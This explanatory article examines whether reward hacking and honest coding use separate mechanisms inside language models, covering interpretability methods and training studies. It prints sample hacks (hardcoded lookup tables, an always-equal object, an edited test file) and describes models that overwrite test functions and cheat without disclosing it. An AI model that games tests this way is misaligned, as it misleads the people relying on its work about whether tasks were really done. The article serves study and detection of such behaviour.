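# Whether reward hacking and honest problem solving use separate mechanisms inside AI models

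## Reward hacking in coding tasks and how model internals are studied

An AI system hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, without doing the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no messes in an office, and so could earn its reward by disabling its vision. Language models that write code now supply many real cases, because the automatic tests that grade their work have gaps. Two programs can earn the same reward in very different ways, but it is much harder to tell whether different mechanisms inside the model produced them.

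### How tests become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. In a typical round, the training system gives the model a programming task, and the model writes a solution, often over several turns in which it runs commands and reads error messages. A grading program then runs tests, each of which feeds the code some input and compares the output with an expected value. The score might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely.

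One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If one passing attempt solved the task and the other tricked the tests, both are reinforced equally, as Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?*. The method scales because no human has to judge the code, but this also means that nobody notices the exploits.

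Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward. The gold reward is the score that a complete check of the intended task would give, which is impractical to compute for most real software. Researchers usually use a second set of tests instead. The visible tests determine the reward, and the hidden tests are run afterwards to check whether the code does its job. In a few artificial tasks, the gold reward is easy to compute. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit the file that checks its answer, so it can easily earn the proxy reward without solving the puzzle, but simple arithmetic is enough to verify the answer. They count an attempt as a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the gold reward is 0.

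Developers try to avoid rewarding hacks during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which developers graded each submission in a separate environment and removed project history that might contain the answer. A second model then examined every submission that passed the tests, and those it classed as successful hacks received no reward. This approach depends on the second model correctly distinguishing hacks from honest solutions.

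### One function, six solutions

Take a function `median(xs)`. It should sort a list of numbers and return the middle one or, if the list has even length, the average of the two in the middle. There are three visible tests, and all of them happen to use lists of odd length:

```python
median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
median([7]) == 7
median([2, 9, 2, 8, 2]) == 2
```

A hidden test checks that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` gives 2.5. Here are six ways to earn full reward.

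```python
# 1. General solution
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2

# 2. Odd-only solution
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]

# 3. Patched solution
def median(xs):
    if xs == [2, 9, 2, 8, 2]:
        return 2
    s = sorted(set(xs))
    return s[len(s) // 2]

# 4. Lookup table
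def median(xs):
    table = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (7,): 7, (2, 9, 2, 8, 2): 2}
    return table[tuple(xs)]

# 5. Always-equal object
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def median(xs):
    return Anything()

# 6. Edited test file (a change to test.py)
def all_tests_pass():
    return True
```

The odd-only solution returns 3 on the hidden test. The patched solution has a bug because `set` discards repeated values, which is why the list with three 2s came out as 8. The extra branch hides that one failure but doesn't fix the bug. The lookup table contains no method for finding a median. Both the patch and the table are special-casing, which is code that gives the right output only for the inputs the tests use.

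The always-equal object works because `==` in Python calls a method of the object on its left, and this object's method always returns True. It would also pass any hidden test that relies on `==` in the same way. Hidden tests can still catch a model that edits the test file, because the edit affects only the file the model can reach.

Real models use all of these tricks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. Models did so by special-casing tests, editing them, and creating objects with a rigged equality check.

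All six solutions get the same reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as lossy compression, since the grader squeezes many kinds of behaviour into one number and training cannot recover what the number leaves out. It can even prefer the worse behaviour. Imagine one version of a model that writes the general solution nine times in ten and broken code otherwise, and another version that writes the lookup table every time. Scoring all or nothing, the first averages 0.9 on the visible tests and 0.9 on a complete check. The second averages 1 and 0. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable when a reversal of this kind exists:

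$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{gold}}(\pi) > J_{\text{gold}}(\pi')$$

Here π and π′ are two policies (ways of behaving, such as the two versions of the model) and J is the expected reward. They proved that across all possible policies, including randomised ones, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem shows only that a reversal exists, not whether training will find it. Adding an even-length list to the visible tests would help.

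### Where honest work ends

The general solution is honest and the edited test file is a hack. In between it gets murky.

An honest solution is an attempt to do the intended task, whether or not it succeeds, so failing a hidden test is only weak evidence of reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues warn that ordinary mistakes also produce programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that hidden tests misjudged programs in both directions. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an edge case, while three programs by the coding agent Claude Code passed every hidden test by using a heuristic that happened to work on the test data.

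A grey category of "heuristic solutions" includes programs that solve small inputs properly but print 0 for all large ones. On 145 problems with fair tests, Claude Code running Sonnet 4 hardcoded test answers in 2.1% of cases and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) uses gold scores to classify solutions that score at least 0.8 on the proxy. It calls a solution a hack if its gold score is below 0.1, and "narrow-honest" if its gold score is between 0.1 and 0.8. Under this rule, the label for a median function that works only on odd-length lists depends on which lists are used to test it. If half the lists in the complete check have even length, the function scores about 0.5 and counts as narrow-honest. If nineteen in twenty do, the same code scores 0.05 and counts as a hack.

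Another way to identify a hack is to have a judge read the code. The judge's instructions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) define a hack as code whose purpose is to pass the tests without solving the general problem. This is closer to what people mean by the word, but it is hard to infer a purpose from two lines of Python. A model might write the odd-only solution because the even case played no part in its computation, or because it worked through the tests and found no even-length list. The program is identical either way. A branch that looks suspicious may also be legitimate. For example, `if xs == []: return 0` has the same form as the patch, but the task description may ask for it.

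Many researchers classify behaviour by acts or rules rather than purposes. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) allows reading the test file but counts tampering with it as a hack, whether or not the tampering works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that the label need not imply intent to deceive. In *CheatBench* (2026), Phan, Yang and colleagues take the setting into account, so consulting a published proof is cheating in a job interview but fine in an ordinary request. Gui treats reproducing a fix memorised in training as honest because the model already had the knowledge when the run began, though not everyone would agree.

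*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two labels for reward hacking. The first records whether the final code and tests contain a shortcut. The second also requires the shortcut to succeed, meaning that the code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. A lookup table with a typo that makes it fail the visible tests gets only the first label.

These rules are workable, and experiments need them, but they don't settle how to classify the odd-only solution, because that depends on how the model arrived at the code. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows this, but in AISI's cybersecurity tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. The remaining evidence is the model's internal computation.

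### Reading and changing a model's computation

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the list. These lists are the model's activations. As a simplified example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, which average (1, 1) while a model writes general solutions and (4, 1) while it writes lookup tables.

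A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies. The simplest recipe, which Beigi and colleagues use, subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{hack}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} = (4, 1) - (1, 1) = (3, 0)$$

The score of a new activation h is its scalar projection onto v, v·h/‖v‖. For example, the activation (3, 2) scores 3, which is closer to the lookup tables' scores than to the general solutions' scores.

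A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. In the toy case, it could be a rule that flags any value above 2.5. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe that identifies lookup tables may also be detecting only the many digits and brackets they contain.

AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest attempt, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two hacks score 3 and 1.5 and two honest attempts score 2 and 1, the hack scores higher in three of the four possible pairings and the AUC is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues compute AUC separately for each programming problem and then average the results. Otherwise a detector could get a high AUC just by learning which problems are easy to cheat on.

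An AUC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank hacks below non-hacks. On problems where the model could edit the tests, several detectors trained to spot only successful hacks had AUCs between 0.133 and 0.650 when used to rank attempted hacks. Much of an apparent finding about a model's internals can therefore depend on which attempts were labelled as hacks.

Ablation removes a component or direction from the computation to see what depends on it. For a direction, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

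$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

This turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). If the model then stops writing lookup tables but still writes good general solutions, the direction mattered specifically for the hack. If the model gets worse at both, the direction carried something they share, perhaps the ability to write Python.

Steering pushes the activation along the direction while the model runs. For example, adding two units along the direction (1, 0) turns (3, 2) into (5, 2). If the model then writes lookup tables more often, the direction can influence that behaviour. But a strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a careful experiment also includes pushes of the same size in random directions.

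Directions and probes require the researcher to choose a property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, usually called features, from a large dictionary. While a model writes the lookup table, the active features might stand for "Python dictionary", "number copied from earlier text" and "test file". People label each feature by looking at which texts activate it, and the labels can be wrong.

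A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. When a model writes the lookup table, one component might locate `[3, 1, 2]` in the test file, and another might copy the 2 that follows it. Researchers trace a circuit by altering components and checking whether the output changes. A circuit explains more than a probe because it shows how information moves through the model and how the model uses it. Tracing a circuit also takes far more work, and a circuit traced on one prompt may not apply to another.

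### Why a separate mechanism would matter

To write the lookup table, the model has to parse the tests, match inputs with outputs and produce valid code, and the general solution needs many of the same skills. Hacking might still have its own mechanism, which an ablation could remove without harming honest work. Or both kinds of work might use the same skills, with a separate choice signal, an internal state that determines which of the two the model does. It is also possible that there is no boundary between them. The odd-only solution, the patch and the table may all just be code that training made more likely, and they may differ only by degree inside the model, as they do in the code itself.

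Whether reward hacking and honest problem solving use separate mechanisms matters for mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for different internal reasons than it did on a set of reference examples. If a model uses the same computation to write an odd-only median by mistake as it does to write one deliberately, the detector cannot tell them apart. The difference also has to be unusual, and some models now hack often. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published hacking rates across 25 test scenarios, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Reference examples drawn from runs like Gemini's would contain more hacks than honest attempts.

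## What would count as separate mechanisms

Reward hacking and honest problem solving could use separate mechanisms, use the same skills but differ in a signal that determines which one the model does, or lie on a continuum with no boundary inside the model. Each hypothesis predicts something different about how a model writes the median functions.

If the mechanisms are separate, some components of the model produce lookup tables and rigged equality checks, others produce general code, and neither group contributes much to the other's output. Removing the hacking components should then stop the model from writing lookup tables without making it worse at writing a general median function.

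If reward hacking and honest problem solving use the same skills and a signal inside the model chooses between them, flipping that signal should make the model write a general solution instead of a lookup table. Damaging the shared skills should make the model worse at both hacking and honest problem solving.

If reward hacking and honest problem solving lie on a continuum, the programs differ only in how far beyond the tests they keep working. The lookup table works for three lists, the odd-only solution for every list of odd length, and the general solution for all lists. Measurements inside the model should then place the odd-only solution between the other two, with no sharp gap on either side.

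Different hypotheses may fit different hacks in the same model. There is no sharp line between special-casing and ordinary incomplete code, but editing the test file is a distinct action, so a choice signal seems more likely to appear there.

### Four tests

A probe that distinguishes hacks from honest attempts gives the weakest evidence, because it may detect something that merely accompanies the hack. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. A hacking probe with an AUC of 1 therefore fits all three hypotheses, including a continuum, where every lookup table could still score above every general solution. A failed probe is also limited evidence, and Barez, Wu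 and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

Steering is stronger evidence because the researcher changes the activations and measures how often the model hacks. Part of any change may come from the disturbance itself, so Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, subtracts the effect of a control intervention:

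$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_v) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here Δ(I_v) is the change from intervening along the chosen direction and Δ(I₀) is the change from the control. How to interpret the difference depends heavily on the control. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a note that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer, and looked for a direction that carried this cue into the model's later explanation of its answer. In the strongest case, the direction had a larger effect than random directions with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect had little to do with the cue.

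Successful steering shows that a direction can produce hacking on the prompts tested. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, it doesn't show that the model normally hacks that way, because the push may bypass the computation that would usually come first. It also does little to separate the hypotheses, since the same push could flip a choice signal, start dedicated hacking machinery or move the model along a continuum. Increasing the push in small steps helps a bit, because on a continuum the model's preference for a lookup table should rise smoothly. Seeing that rise requires tracking probabilities, since the written code can only jump from one program to another.

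Ablation can go further and produce a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only hacking and removing another harms only honest solving. The idea comes from research on brain injuries. Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes two patients, HM and KF. After surgery, HM could repeat back a string of digits but could not form new long-term memories. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words normally. HM's case fit the leading theory that memories must pass through the short-term store to reach the long-term one, but KF's did not.

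One patient alone is weak evidence because the impaired task might simply be harder. For models, Barez and colleagues measure how much a behaviour B depends on a component S with

$$\text{necessity}(S,B) = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}(B)}{M(B)}$$

where M(B) is the intact model's success at B and M₋S(B) is its success with S removed. A double dissociation needs a component with a necessity near 1 for hacking and near 0 for honest solving, and another component with the reverse.

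The most demanding test is whether the two programs earned a high reward for different reasons. The general median passes because the tests expect true medians and the code computes them, whereas the lookup table passes because it contains whatever values the tests expect. If someone changed the second visible test to expect `median([7])` to be 8, much as ImpossibleBench made its tests contradict the instructions, a model that copies values from the tests would still get full reward, but a model that computes medians would not.

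The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to make this kind of test precise. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes to define formally what an explanation is, find specific explanations for important behaviours, and then check whether a given explanation accounts for a particular instance of a behaviour. ARC considered finding the explanations the main technical risk. The test will have no standard score until someone completes this plan. Passing it would matter most for anomaly detection, which depends on differences in the reasons for an output. But passing it would not show that the two programs come from different parts, since a single code-writer could produce both.

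### A toy model with two code-writers

A toy coding model has four components. One reads the problem, one predicts what the tests check, one writes general code, and one writes test-specific code. The model always attempts an honest solution on some prompts and always attempts a hack on others. Honest success is the share of honest prompts on which its program passes a complete check. Hacking success is the share of hacking prompts on which its test-specific program passes the visible tests. All the numbers are invented.

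| Component removed | Honest success | Hacking success |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| Problem reader | 5% | 60% |
| Test predictor | 70% | 5% |
| General-code writer | 5% | 88% |
| Test-specific-code writer | 79% | 5% |

The two writers show a double dissociation, meaning that each is needed for one behavior and hardly needed for the other. The general-code writer has a necessity of 1 − 5/80 = 0.94 for honest solving and 1 − 88/90 = 0.02 for hacking. The test-specific writer has a necessity of 0.01 for honest solving and 0.94 for hacking.

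The reader and the test predictor also dissociate, even though honest solving and hacking each use both. Losing the reader mostly hurts honest solving, because a model can often build a lookup table without understanding the task. Losing the test predictor mostly hurts hacking, but it also prevents some honest solutions that relied on the tests as examples. Davies makes the same point about the mind, where damage to each of two modules can produce a double dissociation between tasks that use both modules but rely on them to different degrees.

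Kadlec and van Rooij use a stricter pattern called reversed association, which is enough to infer at least two processes. Performance on the two tasks has to change in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. The toy model meets this condition when its writers are left out. Removing the reader lowers both success rates. A model without the test predictor is better at honest work and worse at hacking than a model without the reader. The toy model does have two processes, but neither is used only for hacking.

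A badly designed experiment can find a dissociation even when hacking and honest problem solving rely on the same process. Suppose a model uses a single coding skill for both, and a researcher damages that skill by different amounts. Mild damage leaves honest success at 55% and hacking success at 90%, while severe damage leaves them at 30% and 5%. The model is then better at hacking after mild damage but better at honest work after severe damage. This can happen because the ability to write lookup tables survives some damage and then collapses, while the ability to write general code declines steadily.

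The giveaway is that the mildly damaged model beats the severely damaged one at both tasks. Davies, drawing on the psychologist Tim Shallice, therefore requires a cross-over between the patients. Write H for honest success and K for hacking success, with −T for removing the test-specific writer and −G for removing the general one. The condition is

$$H_{-T} > H_{-G} \quad\text{and}\quad K_{-T} < K_{-G}$$

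The writers in the table meet this condition, since 79 is more than 5 and 5 is less than 88. Damage to a single shared resource cannot produce this pattern, provided that losing more of the resource never improves performance on either task.

A double dissociation can also occur along a continuum. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different parts of their vision. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, and the other has the opposite problem. This doesn't show that the eye has separate modules for the two angles. Lookup tables and general solutions might likewise be distant points on a continuum. An experiment on hacking should therefore include intermediate cases, such as the odd-only solution and the patched one, and test whether the damage changes gradually from one to the next.

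### One code-writer and a choice signal

Now suppose the model has one code-writer instead of two, and a choice signal c that is 1 for a hack and 0 for an honest attempt. The prompt sets c, and the code-writer writes the code for both hacks and honest attempts. Each activation consists of c and a number k that the code-writer uses to produce working code. Two honest attempts have activations (0, 2) and (0, 5), and two hacks have (1, 2) and (1, 5).

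A probe that reads c scores both hacks at 1 and both honest attempts at 0. It ranks the hack above the honest attempt in all four pairings, so its AUC is 1. A probe that reads k has an AUC of 0.5. The activations are therefore perfectly separable even though hacks and honest attempts share all the coding skill.

Ablating the choice signal gives an even more misleading result. The numbers are again invented.

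| Change to the model | Honest success | Hacking success |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| Code-writer removed | 5% | 5% |
| Choice signal fixed at 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Choice signal fixed at 1 | 0% | 90% |

A single component produces the perfect double dissociation, with a cross-over, in the last two rows. The success rates in the table depend both on which program the model writes and on how well it can write it. A researcher can separate these by supplying the start of the program, for instance `table = {` for a hack or `s = sorted(xs)` for an honest solution. If the code-writer continues what it is given, fixing c no longer matters and the success rates return to 80% and 90%. In the model with two writers, supplying the start doesn't help if the relevant writer is missing. Researchers can't make this distinction if they report only how often a model hacks.

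The value that replaces the signal matters too. Setting c to 0 sends the signal for "honest" instead of removing the signal, and setting it to the average, 0.5, gives a value the code-writer has no defined response to. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the same problem in real models judging whether statements are true or false. It places interventions on a scale where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Replacing an activation with zero or with its average landed at different points on that scale for different prompts.

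### How much is separate, and at what level

A double dissociation can be extreme even when two abilities share almost all of their machinery. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines using food allergies to work out how the digestive system is organized. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, yet the same system digests both foods, with small chemical differences. Similarly, disabling one small component of a model could stop it from reward hacking, and disabling another could stop it from writing honest code, even if the two behaviors share everything else.

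Barez and colleagues' specificity score captures degrees of separation better. It divides a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. In the first toy table, removing the test-specific writer lowers hacking success by 85 points and honest success by 1 point, so its specificity for hacking is 85/86, or 0.99. The test predictor's is 85/95, or 0.89. The reader's specificity for honest solving is 75/105, or 0.71. With two behaviours, a component that harms both equally scores 0.5, but there is no set score above which mechanisms count as separate.

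The answer also depends on the level of description. In the model with one code-writer, hacking and honest solving share the same code-writing weights and nearly the same circuit, but their activations and decisions differ completely. A researcher comparing weights would report one mechanism, while a researcher probing activations might report two.

Looking for separate mechanisms at a very fine level can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early Atari console and disabled its transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game, and disabling some of the others stopped only one game. Even those transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the results are unlikely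 to predict anything about a fourth game. A model component that matters only for lookup tables might similarly do something as simple as copying digits.

Studying larger parts of a network doesn't always give more reliable evidence about its mechanisms. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a small network that played *Space Invaders*. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection, had almost no effect. A claim about separate mechanisms therefore has to specify which parts were removed and at what level, such as neurons or connections.

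### Harmless ablations, harmful ablations and controls

If removing a component changes nothing, the model may never have used it, or another component may have compensated for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

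Suppose the first toy model had two identical general-code writers. Removing either one would leave honest success at 80%, so both would look useless if tested one at a time, but removing both would cut it to 5%. Fakhar and Hilgetag addressed this problem by removing many combinations of parts and averaging each part's contribution, which is called its Shapley value. In the toy model, adding one writer when both are missing raises honest success by 75 percentage points, and adding the other then has no further effect. Averaged over both orders, each writer contributes 37.5 points. The neuron that had seemed almost irrelevant in Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network was the most important one by this measure.

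Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent compensation isn't a spare part switching on. They found components that normally push against the main signal and push less when that signal weakens. Within the normal range of activations, a component's contribution E to the answer followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, "own" is the component's contribution when that signal is absent, and the slope γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal. Of the 81 testable components in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Removing the main component also stops this opposition, so the net damage understates what that component did. A small drop in hacking after an ablation could have the same cause.

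When disabling a component harms a behaviour, the result is no easier to interpret than when it causes no harm. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird study in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted behaviour only because it disturbed another region downstream. The behaviour recovered once the second region adjusted. A similar problem can occur when ablating parts of language models. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes the loss of a component's information from "spoofing", in which the replacement value gives later components misleading information.

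So an ablation needs controls, and the simplest is to remove random parts of the same size. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that involved copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five most important heads and the other half to evaluate them. Removing one of these heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for a random head. Removing a random head from the same layers had only a slightly larger effect than removing any random head.

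This showed that the five heads mattered, but not that they were specialised for copying. Huang also measured the damage to arithmetic. The extra harm to copying was only weakly distinguishable from what random heads produced (p = 0.078), and it faded in a larger run (p = 0.274). If researchers studying hacking used only the random control, they could easily mistake a general-purpose component for a hacking component.

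Researchers can guard against this by also removing a skill direction, found, for example, by subtracting the average activation of failed honest attempts from that of successful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that removing a hack direction cuts hacking success from 90% to 40%, removing the skill direction does the same, and removing a random direction cuts it only to 87%. If the hack and skill removals also both lower honest success from 80% to 35%, the hack direction may just carry coding skill. If removing the hack direction instead leaves honest success at 78%, that explanation fails. When the two directions overlap, a researcher can subtract the part of the hack direction that lies along the skill direction and repeat the ablation with what remains.

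The model also has to be able to do the honest tasks. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right before any ablation, so accuracy could not fall, and Huang had to measure the probability of the right answer instead. If a researcher measured honest skill by accuracy on programming problems the model never solves, every ablation would seem harmless.

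## How hacking develops out of problem-solving skill

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) say that the same inventiveness produces both good solutions and exploits, and that the outcome depends on how well the reward captures the task. One example is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. Another is Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

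The thesis that hacking develops out of honest problem-solving skill is plausible as a claim about training. A learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns reward, and the search does not distinguish clever solutions to the intended task from clever exploits. But a single search process can still produce separate mechanisms, just as natural selection produced both eyes and kidneys, which share little machinery. Whether hacking grows out of honest skill inside a model is therefore a separate question, and the best evidence comes from following models through training.

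### From judging code to exploiting tests

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an openly available coding model, on 3,200 competition problems. They used GRPO and rewarded each program according to the share of tests it passed from an incomplete set. The tests had three deliberate weaknesses. They accepted objects with a rigged equality check, like the always-equal object in the median example, and they let a program call `sys.exit` to end the run early or change how tests behave through `conftest.py`, a file that the testing tool loads automatically. The model saw only the problem statement, so it had to find these weaknesses by trial and error.

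During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of programs. For each program, they asked whether it solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass the tests while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5.

The score for judging correctness crossed the researchers' threshold first, near step 27, followed by the scores for predicting the tests near step 47 and reasoning about exploits near step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning that at least a quarter of attempts were hacks at two checks in a row, began only near step 164.

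This order fits the continuity thesis well. Honest programmers also need to judge whether code is correct and predict what tests will check, so the model seems to acquire general skills first and apply them to exploits later. But the order alone doesn't show that hacking depends on those skills. Children learn to walk before they read, but reading doesn't depend on walking.

The graders also looked for clear, specific answers without seeing the test results, so a confident wrong answer could score well. At step 40, after the score for judging correctness had crossed its threshold, the model still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning. The model therefore became ready to give clear verdicts near step 27, but many of those verdicts were wrong.

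Some hacks also appeared before the model could explain why they worked. At step 40, for example, it wrote an object that always compares as equal and described it as a way of ensuring equality with the target, about 60 steps before its exploit-reasoning score crossed the threshold. A model evidently doesn't need to be able to explain an exploit to stumble on it, but that ability might still help it hack regularly.

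The scores predict later hacking better than current behaviour does, so something relevant was building up before the hacks became common. Beigi and colleagues combined the scores into one number, the share of the fixed hacks for which the model's answers to all three questions scored at least 4. Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but had a high combined score were hacking in 37% of attempts 20 steps later. Those that already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low combined score were hacking in only 25%.

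Meanwhile, the programs' pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86, but their pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. As fully correct programs became rarer, narrow-honest programs, which do only part of the task, became more common, and then hacks took over.

These proportions across many attempts can't show whether hacking develops along a continuum, with the model's code covering less and less of the task until it covers none. The model might instead have three separate habits of writing general code, writing narrow code and returning an always-equal object. Training could shift attempts from one habit to the next and produce the same curves without the model ever writing a program intermediate between the last two. An odd-only median, for example, has almost no code in common with an always-equal object. Following the same problem from checkpoint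 to checkpoint would show whether its solutions change gradually or jump. Ablating the directions for the three abilities reduced narrow-honest programs as well as hacks, which hints that the two share some mechanism.

### Changing the reward halfway

Near step 180, when the model was hacking in about 40% of attempts, Beigi and colleagues copied it several times and continued training each copy with a different reward. For three copies, they fixed two of the weaknesses and left a different one open each time. Sixty steps later, each copy was mainly exploiting the one left open. One copy rigged equality checks in 61% of attempts, another used `conftest.py` hacks in 54%, and the third used `sys.exit` hacks in 49%. The copies' ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did.

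So the model had learned more than one fixed trick. It's less clear that it had learned a general skill of finding exploits, because a model that already used all three occasionally would shift in the same way. Training would only have to strengthen the one that still earned reward. A harder test would use a weakness the model had never encountered.

Another copy received the gold reward. Its hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and fully correct programs recovered to nearly half of attempts. But its combined score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps with the gold reward, the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

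Training with the gold reward seems to have changed what the model did much more than what it could explain. This would happen if the model used one mechanism to write code and a signal to choose between hacking and honest solving, and training reset the signal but left the skills alone. However, separate hacking machinery could produce the same result. Training mostly adjusts the parts of a model that affect its attempts, so machinery the model had stopped using might survive 80 steps largely intact.

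There is a more mundane explanation too. GRPO can strengthen a hack only if one turns up among the attempts. If a model hacks 3% of the time and makes eight attempts at each problem, the chance that at least one is a hack is

$$1 - 0.97^8 \approx 0.22$$

A model that hacks once in 10,000 attempts has a hacking rate below 0.001, so a small leftover habit could account for much of the faster return to hacking. To check, one could train a fresh copy on the gold reward for the same 260 steps and then switch it to the flawed tests. If it also started hacking within about 22 steps, ordinary coding skill, rather than earlier experience of hacking, would explain the speed.

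Beigi and colleagues also gave one copy random rewards. Its combined score dropped from 0.74 to about 0.15 in 70 steps, while the score of a copy whose tests had all three weaknesses fixed stayed at 0.73. Honest training may preserve the ability to explain hacks because both draw on an understanding of code and tests. But the random rewards may simply have made the model worse at everything, including answering questions.

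### Test rewriting in two small models

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a less orderly path to hacking. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion) on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. They chose these models because the models' developers had not yet made reinforcement learning with checkable answers a standard part of training, so any hacking would probably be new.

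A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that checked their work, although no prompt told them to do so. Wu and Tang describe three phases, which appeared with all five random seeds they tried for each model:

- For roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the test function, but most of them failed because the model's own solution could not pass the new tests.
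- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon dominated.

The first phase looks fairly innocent in the examples that Wu and Tang print. At step 5, Llama tried to recover a list of numbers from a shuffled list that also contained their doubles. It added three tests of its own, all with correct expected answers, but its function failed the first. At the same step, Phi tried to decide whether two strings are one edit apart, and one of its tests wrongly expected the answer to be no for "abc" and "abdc".

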